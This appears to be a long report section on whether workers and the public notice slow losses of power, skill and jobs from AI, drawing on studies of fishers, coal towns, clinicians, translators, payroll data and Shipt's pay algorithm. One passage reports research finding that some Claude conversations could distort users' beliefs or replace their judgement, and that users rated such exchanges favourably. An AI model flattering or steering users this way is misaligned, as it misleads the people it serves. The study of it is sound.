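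Pauly was criticising his own profession, though people often use his idea to argue that the public can't perceive slow change. As a remedy, he proposed taking old anecdotes seriously. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. By the 1990s the tuna had gone from those waters.

Fishers' own baselines also shift. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo, Callum Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California*, interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many once-productive fishing grounds as the youngest. Some in the community still knew about the decline, but the researchers had to ask its older members to learn of it.

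In a workplace, the equivalent of the old fisher is someone who did the job before the software came. The Norwegian metalworkers of the 1970s knew how their workshops had run without computers. Call centres and warehouses often have high staff turnover and could lose that memory within a few years. If gradual disempowerment takes decades, there may be no one left who remembers its start from their own working life.

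### Quiet without consent

Political scientists used to look for power mainly in open disputes, by asking who won. Others pointed out that the powerful can also keep an issue off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which power can shape what people want or think possible, so that they accept their position and no dispute arises.

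Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel towns. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to delay the issue, without much lobbying.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) tested these ideas in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had bought much of the land there in the late nineteenth century. Gaventa asked why people living in severe poverty beside such wealth had mostly stayed quiet. He concluded that people who depended on the company for jobs and housing lost their early fights, learned to expect defeat, and in time stopped raising the issues. The miners' union did not reliably help. Many local miners stayed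 loyal to Tony Boyle, the union's corrupt president, even against a reformer who wanted to give members more say. Workers therefore can't always rely on unions to detect lost influence, because a union may itself have stopped looking for it.

Claims that quiet people have misjudged their interests are hard to prove, because an observer would have to know those interests better than they do. Gaventa addressed this by watching what happened when the balance of power changed. By the 1970s residents were organising against strip mining and the low taxes on the company's land. He took this as evidence that their earlier quiet had not been consent. It may also mean that many of them had known what was wrong all along.

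In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the anthropologist James Scott argued that subordinate groups often defer to their superiors in public and criticise them in private. He doubted that many people believe their subordination is right, but found it more plausible that they come to see it as inevitable. A person who thinks a change is inevitable can still describe it accurately to someone she trusts. When a panel of workers reports nothing, they may have noticed nothing or may be afraid to speak, and anonymity can help only if they are afraid.

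### Harms without a name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave another reason in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A society's shared concepts develop mostly around the experiences of people with power, so others may lack the words to make sense of what happens to them. Fricker calls this disadvantage hermeneutical injustice.

Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until the mid-1970s. A professor groped her repeatedly, and she developed stress symptoms and eventually resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not say clearly why she had left, and officials turned her down. Wood went to Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley and her colleagues found that they all had similar stories. In 1975 the group looked for a name to put on their posters and settled on "sexual harassment". By 1986 the US Supreme Court had accepted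 that sexual harassment could be a form of sex discrimination.

Wood's case is also the best reply to Fricker's argument, because the people who lacked the concept produced it themselves. Wood already knew that something was badly wrong. Without the concept, she couldn't explain it to an official, and none of the women could see that they had the same problem. Once they compared experiences, they named it fairly quickly.

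The reply is weaker for structural harms, because people may not feel the injury at all. Wood didn't need a concept to know that a man had groped her, but a driver who has lost bargaining power may feel only that the job has become a bit worse. Academics have also coined much of the vocabulary for AI's effects on power. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic management" in 2015, after studying drivers for Uber and Lyft. Dewey might have expected researchers to name what the drivers had experienced.

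Harms can also take a long time to be recognised. Women had put up with sexual harassment for generations before anyone named it. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies develop "antibodies" to the dangers of new technology, such as spam, online radicalisation and addictive apps, but only slowly and painfully. They worry that AI will produce subtler versions of these dangers faster than people can learn to recognise them.

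### How many witnesses it takes

Participation brings in more observers, which should raise the chance that somebody notices a harm. Suppose each of *n* people notices it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each person misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person notices is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

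| Chance that one person notices (*p*) | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each person has only a slight chance of noticing, a larger group can make up for it. With *p* at 0.001, about 2,560 people would have the same 92% chance as 50 people with *p* at 0.05. If each person's chance is zero, adding more people doesn't help. For anyone who looks only at pay slips, the chance of noticing the falling labour share in the example above is close to zero.

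The formula assumes that people notice or miss things independently, but colleagues read the same company emails and use the same software. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new tool's harm is invisible to everyone in a workplace, and otherwise each person has a 10% chance of noticing it. The average chance per person is still 5%, but a group of 50 would notice the harm about 50% of the time instead of 92%, and a group of 5,000 would hardly do better.

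Differences within a group have the opposite effect. If 45 of the 50 people can't notice the harm at all, but five long-serving employees each have a 50% chance, the average is again 5%, yet the chance that somebody notices is 97%. An organiser who suspects a shared blind spot should therefore look for different people, such as older workers, recent arrivals from other firms, or staff at a site that hasn't adopted the tool, because adding more people like those already in the group won't help much.

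The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each of 50 people has a 5% chance of reporting a harm that doesn't exist, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single report from a large group is weak evidence by itself. The group must also be willing to listen to the one member who is right.

### Misjudging one's own speed and skill

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in 2025 that is often cited as proof that people misjudge AI's effect on them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by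 20%, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

The programmers misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect on work they had just done. But outsiders did worse. Economists whom METR asked to predict the result expected a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. If this trial counts against relying on the people affected, it counts at least as much against relying on experts who work without measurements.

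METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests that the slowdown is a poor guide to later tools. Of its 57 programmers, the ten from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and the new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR did not trust these figures, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence on whether people still misjudge their speed. It does show Pauly's problem in practice, since the comparison depends on people working without AI, and that condition is disappearing because they no longer want to return to it.

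The 2025 study *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, examined records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

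The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the drop is worrying. But the study was observational, and critics pointed out that the centres' workload had risen over the same period, which could also have made doctors less thorough. The study is evidence that a skill may decline quickly, and records helped to reveal the decline. But the doctors were not asked whether they had noticed any change, so the study doesn't establish that the decline was hidden from them.

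Both studies measure individual performance, a programmer's speed and a doctor's detection rate, which an employer can check by timing tasks or counting adenomas. Bargaining power is harder to judge because it depends on what would happen in a dispute that may never take place. If people can misjudge how long their own work took, they may misjudge their bargaining power too. But they also learn about power in ways they don't learn about speed, for example when a manager refuses a request he would once have granted.

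### Satisfied users

People may also enjoy the exchanges that weaken their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used the term for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgement, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. For example, a person might ask the assistant to write every message to a romantic partner and send the messages unchanged.

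Researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common type of severe disempowerment potential, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some type.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This fits Elster's worry that people can be content with a loss, although a user who wants someone else to decide may simply be getting what she wants.

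When there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, which suggests that they hadn't noticed. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted moral judgements that weren't theirs. The method partly explains this contrast, because one sign of such harm was that users expressed regret, so anyone who never came back to complain would not have been counted.

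Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The finding about ratings is awkward for a company that trains its models partly on user feedback, so it doesn't look chosen to flatter Anthropic. But outsiders can't easily check private conversations, and the classifiers were Claude models. Their ratings were mostly within one step of human reviewers' ratings on a four-step scale.

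Sharma and colleagues distinguish this loss from a structural loss of power. A person can believe false things and act against her values in a society where people collectively hold plenty of power, or think clearly in one where they hold very little. The paper suggests that the two losses could be linked if teams of people and AI whose work poorly reflects human values outcompete people working alone, but its data do not test this. It also notes that losing a skill need not mean losing power, as when navigators come to rely on satellite positioning instead of the stars.

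### What a survey leaves out

The public may notice faults in a product and overlook the decisions behind it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, most of them based on real incidents, and checked with eight specialists that each one illustrated a particular type of failure. In one scenario, a recipe for a guest with a nut allergy contained nuts. Half the respondents saw only the beginning of a scenario and were asked what might go wrong.

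Most respondents' answers were about faulty outputs. About 28% described poor results, and about 27% described invented information. Few mentioned choices that developers make before a product is released, such as collecting data without permission. People who didn't use generative AI raised that problem more often than users did, although they made up only 6.5% of the sample. Li and colleagues suggest that users focus on the failures they experience directly, which would make it hard for them to see decisions made elsewhere.

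The survey is weaker evidence on structural risk. Most scenarios asked respondents to imagine themselves using a chatbot, so they had little reason to think about markets or institutions. Respondents may also have known about problems they didn't mention, especially in a survey that typically took seven minutes. The sample knew more about AI than the general public, with 85% having used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center study that Li and colleagues cite.

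Earlier in the same survey, the researchers had asked for opinions about AI's overall impact. Respondents who mentioned risks there mostly named effects on society. Job losses came up in 12.8% of answers, and a loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. Many people evidently have views on structural change but don't volunteer them when a question is about a recipe. Panels that ask workers only whether a tool functions properly may therefore miss these views. For the same reason, these results can't establish how many people would recognise a structural change in their own workplace.

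### The oncology staff who felt themselves rusting

The fullest account of workers noticing a slow loss is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42 staff for a year at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. They were 15 doctors, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans, and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while using the system.

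At first, planning took 15% less time, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. An administrator called the numbers "gold". After a few months, some clinicians said their intuition was "rusting" and that they accepted plans without knowing why the AI had suggested them. One dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the system.

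This supports much of the case for hidden losses. The performance figures improved while clinicians said their skills had declined. Ehsan and colleagues found that most staff drifted into complacency, and in one discussion participants recalled near-misses that they had not previously connected with fading skills. They also thought that newer dosimetrists were probably at greater risk because they had never fully learned to plan by hand. These newer staff would have no baseline for noticing a decline.

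But the staff raised the alarm themselves, while every official measure was positive. One administrator asked what the problem could be if everything looked good. The clinicians asked for a better way to judge when to rely on the system, and the researchers added a feature that recorded who had made each decision, when and why. Some staff had already taken precautions, such as planning one case a week without AI or betting a coffee on what the system would recommend.

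The study doesn't show how likely a typical worker is to notice such a loss. The researchers asked repeatedly about changes in skill, which may have prompted people to look for them, and they had no measurements of manual planning from before the system arrived. In their one direct check, an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch and took longer than they used to. Some of the "rust" could therefore be a false alarm. The study also covered only one field, whose highly trained workers had unusual reasons to watch their own judgement.

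Late in the project, the researchers and staff drew up a set of questions and warning signs for people working with AI and tried it on seven hospital staff who were new to the study. One doctor said the questions and signs gave them words for something they "were already feeling but couldn't articulate to management". Another participant said that before this, each of them had thought they were going crazy. Like the Cornell women, they had each sensed a problem privately and needed one another, and some outside help, to describe it as a shared one.

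The staff also worried that the hospital would come to see them as expensive supervisors for the AI, and one early-career doctor wondered what being good at the job would mean in ten years. Some used the new decision records to defend their positions. One doctor said the records showed that the AI had missed 23 breaches of radiation dose limits in a month, and Ehsan and colleagues report that the team used such records to prevent a cut in staff.

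They did this without open protest. Staff mentioned confidentiality agreements, one physicist said that unionising was illegal in their state, and another said that they could not risk a fight with management. This fits the pattern Scott described. The researchers had spent months helping the clinicians with AI projects to earn their trust. A hospital questionnaire that asked the same people to sign their names might have recorded no concern.

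## Job displacement: worker reports compared with statistics and forecasts

The hospital staff could not prove that their skills had faded, because nobody had measured those skills beforehand. Job loss is easier to check because employers keep payrolls and tax offices record earnings. Researchers can compare what workers reported, and when, with what happened to jobs, so displacement is a good test of whether workers can give early warning of a structural change. Displacement can include an employer dismissing someone, a client no longer sending a freelancer commissions, or a firm never advertising a post it would once have filled.

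### Translators and illustrators

Many translators and illustrators work freelance, and AI tools that could do part of their work arrived early. The evidence about them built up in roughly this order:

- *2021:* AudioVisual Translators Europe, a federation of subtitlers' associations, published a manifesto criticising how companies used machine translation. Translators had already complained for years about "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft for less than the price of a translation.
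- *December 2022:* Illustrators filled the portfolio website ArtStation with images protesting against AI art. They mainly objected to developers training AI on their pictures, but many also feared for their income.
- *April 2023:* The news site Rest of World interviewed illustrators for Chinese video games. One now earned about a tenth of her old rate for touching up AI images.
- *August 2023:* Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou released a study of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. After the launch of ChatGPT, freelancers in the most exposed occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less.
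- *December 2023:* A contractor wrote on Reddit that the language-learning company Duolingo had dropped translators and kept a few people to check AI output. In January the company confirmed that it had let about 10% of its contractors go, partly because of AI.
- *January 2024:* The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI.
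- *2025:* Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated that the US would have had about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023 without machine translation. Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand on a freelance platform for replaceable work, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% below its expected trend.

In both occupations, individual workers reported the problem before researchers measured it. The Chinese illustrators spoke out roughly four months before the Upwork study, and translators complained years before anyone published an estimate of their losses. Organised evidence from workers came later than the economists' work, with the Society of Authors, a union, running its survey five months after the first platform figures were released.

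Translators were also right to complain, although their number in the US kept growing for most of the period that Frey and Llanos-Paredes studied. It grew more slowly than it would have otherwise, but a statistician who saw only the rising total might have dismissed their complaints.

The survey is much less useful for judging how many people lost work. Books+Publishing's *A third of translators report losing work due to AI* (2024) reports 787 replies, which is about 6% of the membership if every reply came from a member. People who had lost work had more reason to answer. If 6% of translators replied and 36% of them had lost work, the true share could be anywhere from about 2%, if nobody else had lost work, to about 96%, if everybody else had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

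Figures like these can also look better supported than they are when later reports repeat them. A later report from British creative-industry associations, covered by Publishers Weekly, gives the same 36% and 26% for cancelled or redirected commissions. It adds that AI had reduced the earnings of 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators. The matching percentages suggest that all these figures come from the same survey, in which case the report isn't a second measurement.

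### How well people foresee losing their own job

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether workers could foresee losing their jobs, using a long-running American survey of people over 50 and their spouses. Interviewers asked employees for the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months, and a later round recorded whether they had. The data cover 1992 to 2013 and include 26,640 answers.

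On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost it involuntarily. Taken literally, their answers overestimated the risk about fivefold. Of those who answered zero, 1.9% lost their jobs. Hendren warns against treating the answers as exact beliefs, because careless or rounded answers tend to raise the average when an event is rare. Respondents may therefore have been less pessimistic than their answers suggest.

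Their answers still helped to predict who would lose a job. Among people with similar industries, occupations, wages, ages and years in the job, Hendren found that the actual risk rose by about 0.08 of a percentage point for every extra point in a person's answer. Someone who said 60% was about 4 points more likely to lose the job than someone who said 10%, a large difference when the average risk is 3.1%. The pattern was only slightly weaker when Hendren compared the same person's answers at different times, so it wasn't simply that gloomy people had risky jobs.

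Families acted on what they knew, cutting household food spending by 2.7% one to two years before a member became unemployed. Insurers have struggled with this kind of private knowledge. PayCheck Guardian began selling insurance against job loss in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants argued that buyers knew their own situation better than the insurer did.

Workers can thus rank risks of job loss better than an outsider who knows only their occupation and employment history, but they are poor at estimating the probabilities. They also don't foresee unemployment far in advance. Hendren estimates that about 80% of the information about a coming spell arrives in the final year, and only about 10% in the year before that. A few months' notice is useful for a household but short for a government that wants to retrain the workers in an occupation.

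The respondents were 56 years old on average, and they were predicting job loss from any cause. A clerk may have heard a rumour that her office would close without knowing whether clerks elsewhere were at risk. The study is good evidence that people know about risks to their own jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee the decline of an occupation.

### When workers and registers agree that little has happened

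If fear of AI led workers to blame it for setbacks it didn't cause, they would report much more harm than records show. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked for this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including journalists, software developers, office clerks and customer support specialists. They then linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

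One study compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Two years after the launch, it found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. When asked directly whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no. Hardly any of these workers raised a false alarm, even though public debate at the time was full of predictions that AI would take their jobs.

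The workers also reported changes that the registers did not record. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

The survey missed workers whom AI had already displaced from these occupations, because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The registers partly fill this gap because they also follow former employees. People who had worked at chatbot-promoting workplaces before ChatGPT fared no differently from those at other workplaces, whether or not they had since left. The Danish results don't contradict the complaints of translators and illustrators, because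 neither occupation was among the 11.

### Jobs that young people never got

The best-known sign of displacement in official or company records comes from the payroll data of ADP, the largest American payroll processor. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, most recently through June 2026. They divided occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work large language models could do.

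They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

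Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Asking workers may therefore miss this displacement, because the people affected were never hired. They have no colleagues to compare notes with and usually no union. A graduate whose applications fail knows she is struggling to find work, but she can't see whether firms hired an older candidate, left the post empty or automated the work. Only someone with the records could make the comparison across ages and occupations needed to find the pattern.

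Evidence from payroll records was also slow to appear. ADP's data are close to real time, and the gap began to open after 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. Payroll data omit the freelancers in the timeline above, and the main analysis covers full-time employees, so a freelance translator who loses their clients doesn't appear in it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they compare the most and least exposed occupations directly, employment growth for young workers is about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed. The difference falls to about 9 points when they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. This would weaken the case that AI is responsible if graduates did worse for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But the adjustment might also remove some of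 AI's effect, since language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In a national survey, the gap was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample.

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When supervisors work from home, novices learn more slowly and their work is harder to check, so remote firms have a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Ranking occupations by each of these measures gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

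When Lambert and Schindler examined AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either was associated with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They do not conclude that AI has had no effect on jobs. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, summarised by Temple University (2026), also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

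Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work narrows the gap for young workers in their data only from about 18 to 15 points. They find a similar pattern in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The teams may disagree because they define "junior" differently and because Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements rather than payrolls.

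Humlum and Vestergaard found that jobs for young workers also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Their estimates rule out a difference of more than about a third of a percentage point in the share of young staff. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so this encouragement could explain at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the roughly 0.6-point decline. This comparison would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later but had not adopted it.

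This disagreement affects how far worker reports can be trusted. A worker who says "I lost my job to AI" is claiming both that she lost the job and that AI was the cause. She can report the loss reliably, but economists with hundreds of millions of records haven't settled the cause, and a rejected applicant has much less evidence. Workers' reports of the cause are more reliable when they saw the replacement happen, as the Chinese illustrator did when the studio sent her AI-generated images to correct.

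### What layoff notices caught

Governments could ask employers whether AI contributed to layoffs. New York requires private firms with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs, and in March 2025 it began asking these firms whether technological innovation or automation was among the reasons. Employers who say yes must specify the technology, such as AI. According to press reports, none of the employers that filed notices in the first months said yes.

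This is weak evidence of whether AI cost anyone a job in New York. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract bad publicity. The notices also leave out small layoffs, freelancers and unfilled posts. If young people are losing out mainly because firms hire less, layoff notices would not show it.

Employers are more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when they have something to gain. American companies announced roughly 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some of these explanations could be false, because investors may prefer to hear that a firm is automating than that its sales are weak. The Duolingo contractor's post was better evidence than either source because it was specific enough for journalists to put to the company, which confirmed the main point within weeks.

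### Public fears and expert forecasts

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it had surveyed the previous year. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But about six in ten experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with about a third of the public.

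People were less worried about their own jobs. In a separate Pew survey of American workers, 32% expected AI to reduce their job opportunities in the long run. People may be overconfident about their own jobs, or they may know those jobs well and the wider economy mainly from the news. Hendren's results give some reason to take their answers about their own jobs more seriously, at least over a short period.

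Experts' forecasts differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, which would make large disruption unlikely.

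So far, the 2026 evidence on total employment is closer to the view of the less alarmed experts, since payroll records show no general decline. The evidence on young workers has moved in the direction the public feared, with the shortfall growing from 15% to 19% in under a year. But three and a half years of data can't show who was right, because Pew asked about a period that runs into the 2040s.

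### Earlier false alarms

Warnings about automation have a poor record. In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would need less and less human labour, that the link between jobs and income was breaking down, and that the state should therefore guarantee everyone an income. Unemployment averaged 5.2% that year. By 1969 it was 3.5%, and the economy had added more than ten million jobs. A commission that Johnson set up concluded in 1966 that weak demand for goods and services explained most of the unemployment.

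Most of the signatories were not workers reporting on their own jobs. They included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. A few were closer to industrial work, among them James Boggs, who worked at a Chrysler plant in Detroit, and Ralph Helstein, the president of the meatpackers' union. Some local losses were real, as in American coal mining, which had lost more than half its jobs in the 1950s as machines took over. A miner who said that machines were taking his job was often right, and the mistake was to conclude that the whole economy would follow. Worker reports are most likely to mislead when people generalize from them in this way.

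Bank tellers are the usual example of an alarm about a single occupation. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s and took over a teller's most obvious task, but the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling services to customers.

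A teller who saw seven colleagues leave her branch would have reported a real change there but been wrong about tellers in general. The number of tellers fell later, as customers moved to banking by phone and banks closed branches, and by 2023 the United States had only about 350,000. An investigator would have called the warning a false alarm in 2005 and might have called it premature in 2023. The job had changed well before the total fell. As with the oncology staff, a worker can lose part of what made the job skilled without losing the job.

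### Using worker reports to decide where to look

Warnings are less useful when many of them are false. Suppose a country has 100 occupations, and 10 of them are losing work to AI. Researchers survey workers in every occupation about whether AI is reducing their work, and flag an occupation when enough of them say yes. They flag 80% of the occupations that are losing work to AI (8 of 10), but also 30% of the others (27 of 90), perhaps because people there have read alarming news or lost work for another reason.

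The survey then flags 8 real cases (80% of 10) and 27 false ones (30% of 90), so only 8 of the 35 flags (23%) are right. Most flags are wrong even though the survey catches most real losses, because far more occupations have no loss.

Suppose investigators then run a second check on the flagged occupations using other evidence, such as job postings or client invoices. The check confirms 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones.

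| | Real losses | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey flags | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| Also pass the second check | 6.4 | 2.7 | 70% |

The fractions are averages over many such exercises. In this example, neither source alone would justify much confidence. Without the survey, the second check would pass 8 real cases and 9 false ones among all 100 occupations, so fewer than half of the cases it passed would be real.

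A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another association that surveys the same people will probably get the same answers. A check that passes 95% of both real and false cases leaves the share of real cases at 23%, so a trade body that repeats an earlier union figure adds no evidence. Job postings are a better check, but they can be wrong for the same reason as the workers. If remote work has depressed hiring in the same occupations, postings will seem to confirm that AI is responsible. If postings let through 40% of the false alarms, only 37% of the cases that pass are real.

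Warnings are most useful early in a technological change, but they are also most likely to be wrong then, because few occupations face a real loss, perhaps 2 in 100. At that rate, about 5% of the same survey's flags would be right, and the second check would raise this only to about 30%.

Given these figures, worker reports seem more useful for choosing which occupations to investigate than as proof of displacement. About one in ten occupations picked at random would be a real case, compared with about one in four flagged by the survey. A labour ministry with staff for 35 investigations would therefore find about nine real cases by following the survey, instead of three or four. It would be a mistake to pay compensation or restrict a technology based on the survey alone, because roughly three in four flags would be wrong.

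An occupation may be losing jobs even if the survey or the second check does not show it. The survey misses 2 of the 10 real cases and the second check wrongly dismisses another 1.6, so an occupation that fails the check should go back on the list for the next round. Repeating the survey will never reveal some losses, because the people affected are not in the workforce to answer it. To reach them, the ministry would have to question recent graduates and people who have left the occupation, not just current staff and union members. A union may also have its own reasons for stressing some losses over others.

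Investigators could reduce false alarms at the start by wording their questions differently. "Have you lost work because of AI?" requires people to judge a cause that many of them can't see. Investigators could instead ask workers how many commissions they had this year and last, what each one paid, and whether any client now sends them machine drafts to correct. Workers know these things, and investigators could check their answers against the clients' records.

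## Pay, bargaining power and surveillance: what people found by pooling records

Economists can study job losses in payroll data without surveying workers. But a change in the terms of work, such as a lower rate for the same job or a new way of monitoring staff, may appear only in the employer's own systems, and each worker sees only a small part of it. Gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, have gone furthest in pooling what they see, because the app usually gives each of them a record of every job they have done.

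### A text-message calculator for Shipt shoppers

Shipt is an American delivery company, owned by the retailer Target, whose "shoppers" collect goods from stores and drive them to customers. It used to pay them by a formula that anyone could check, which was $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, according to Calacci's *Bargaining with the algorithm*. A $100 order therefore paid $12.50. In 2020 Shipt was moving shoppers, city by city, to a new pay model whose formula it did not publish.

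Shoppers suspected that Shipt's new pay formula had cut their earnings. The American radio programme Marketplace reported complaints that pay had fallen by as much as 30% in the cities where Shipt tried the formula first. Nobody outside the company could verify this. A shopper who had a bad fortnight couldn't tell whether the formula paid less or her customers had ordered less.

Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined the shoppers' campaign that summer and built a tool with Coworker.org, an organisation that supports workers' campaigns. Shoppers texted it images of their pay records. The tool extracted the figures, added them to a shared database and compared each payment with what the old rule would have paid for the same order. For example, a payment of $11 for a $100 order was $1.50 less than the shopper would have received under the old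 rule.

Coworker.org published results from 6,503 records and 213 shoppers in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, and 41% of the shoppers were earning less than they would have under the old pay rule. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, later analysed data from 140 workers. Average pay per order had gone up, but almost half of the workers had taken a pay cut that Shipt never announced, and many had worked shifts that paid less than their state's minimum wage.

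According to Calacci's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*, Shipt defended the new model as fairer and said it matched pay more closely to the labour an order required. Such a model would raise pay for some orders and lower it for others, which roughly matches the data. But Shipt did not release details of the algorithm, so the only way to test its defence was to collect receipts. Shoppers who complained of a cut were often right about their own pay, but average pay rose, so they would have been wrong to say that Shipt had cut pay overall.

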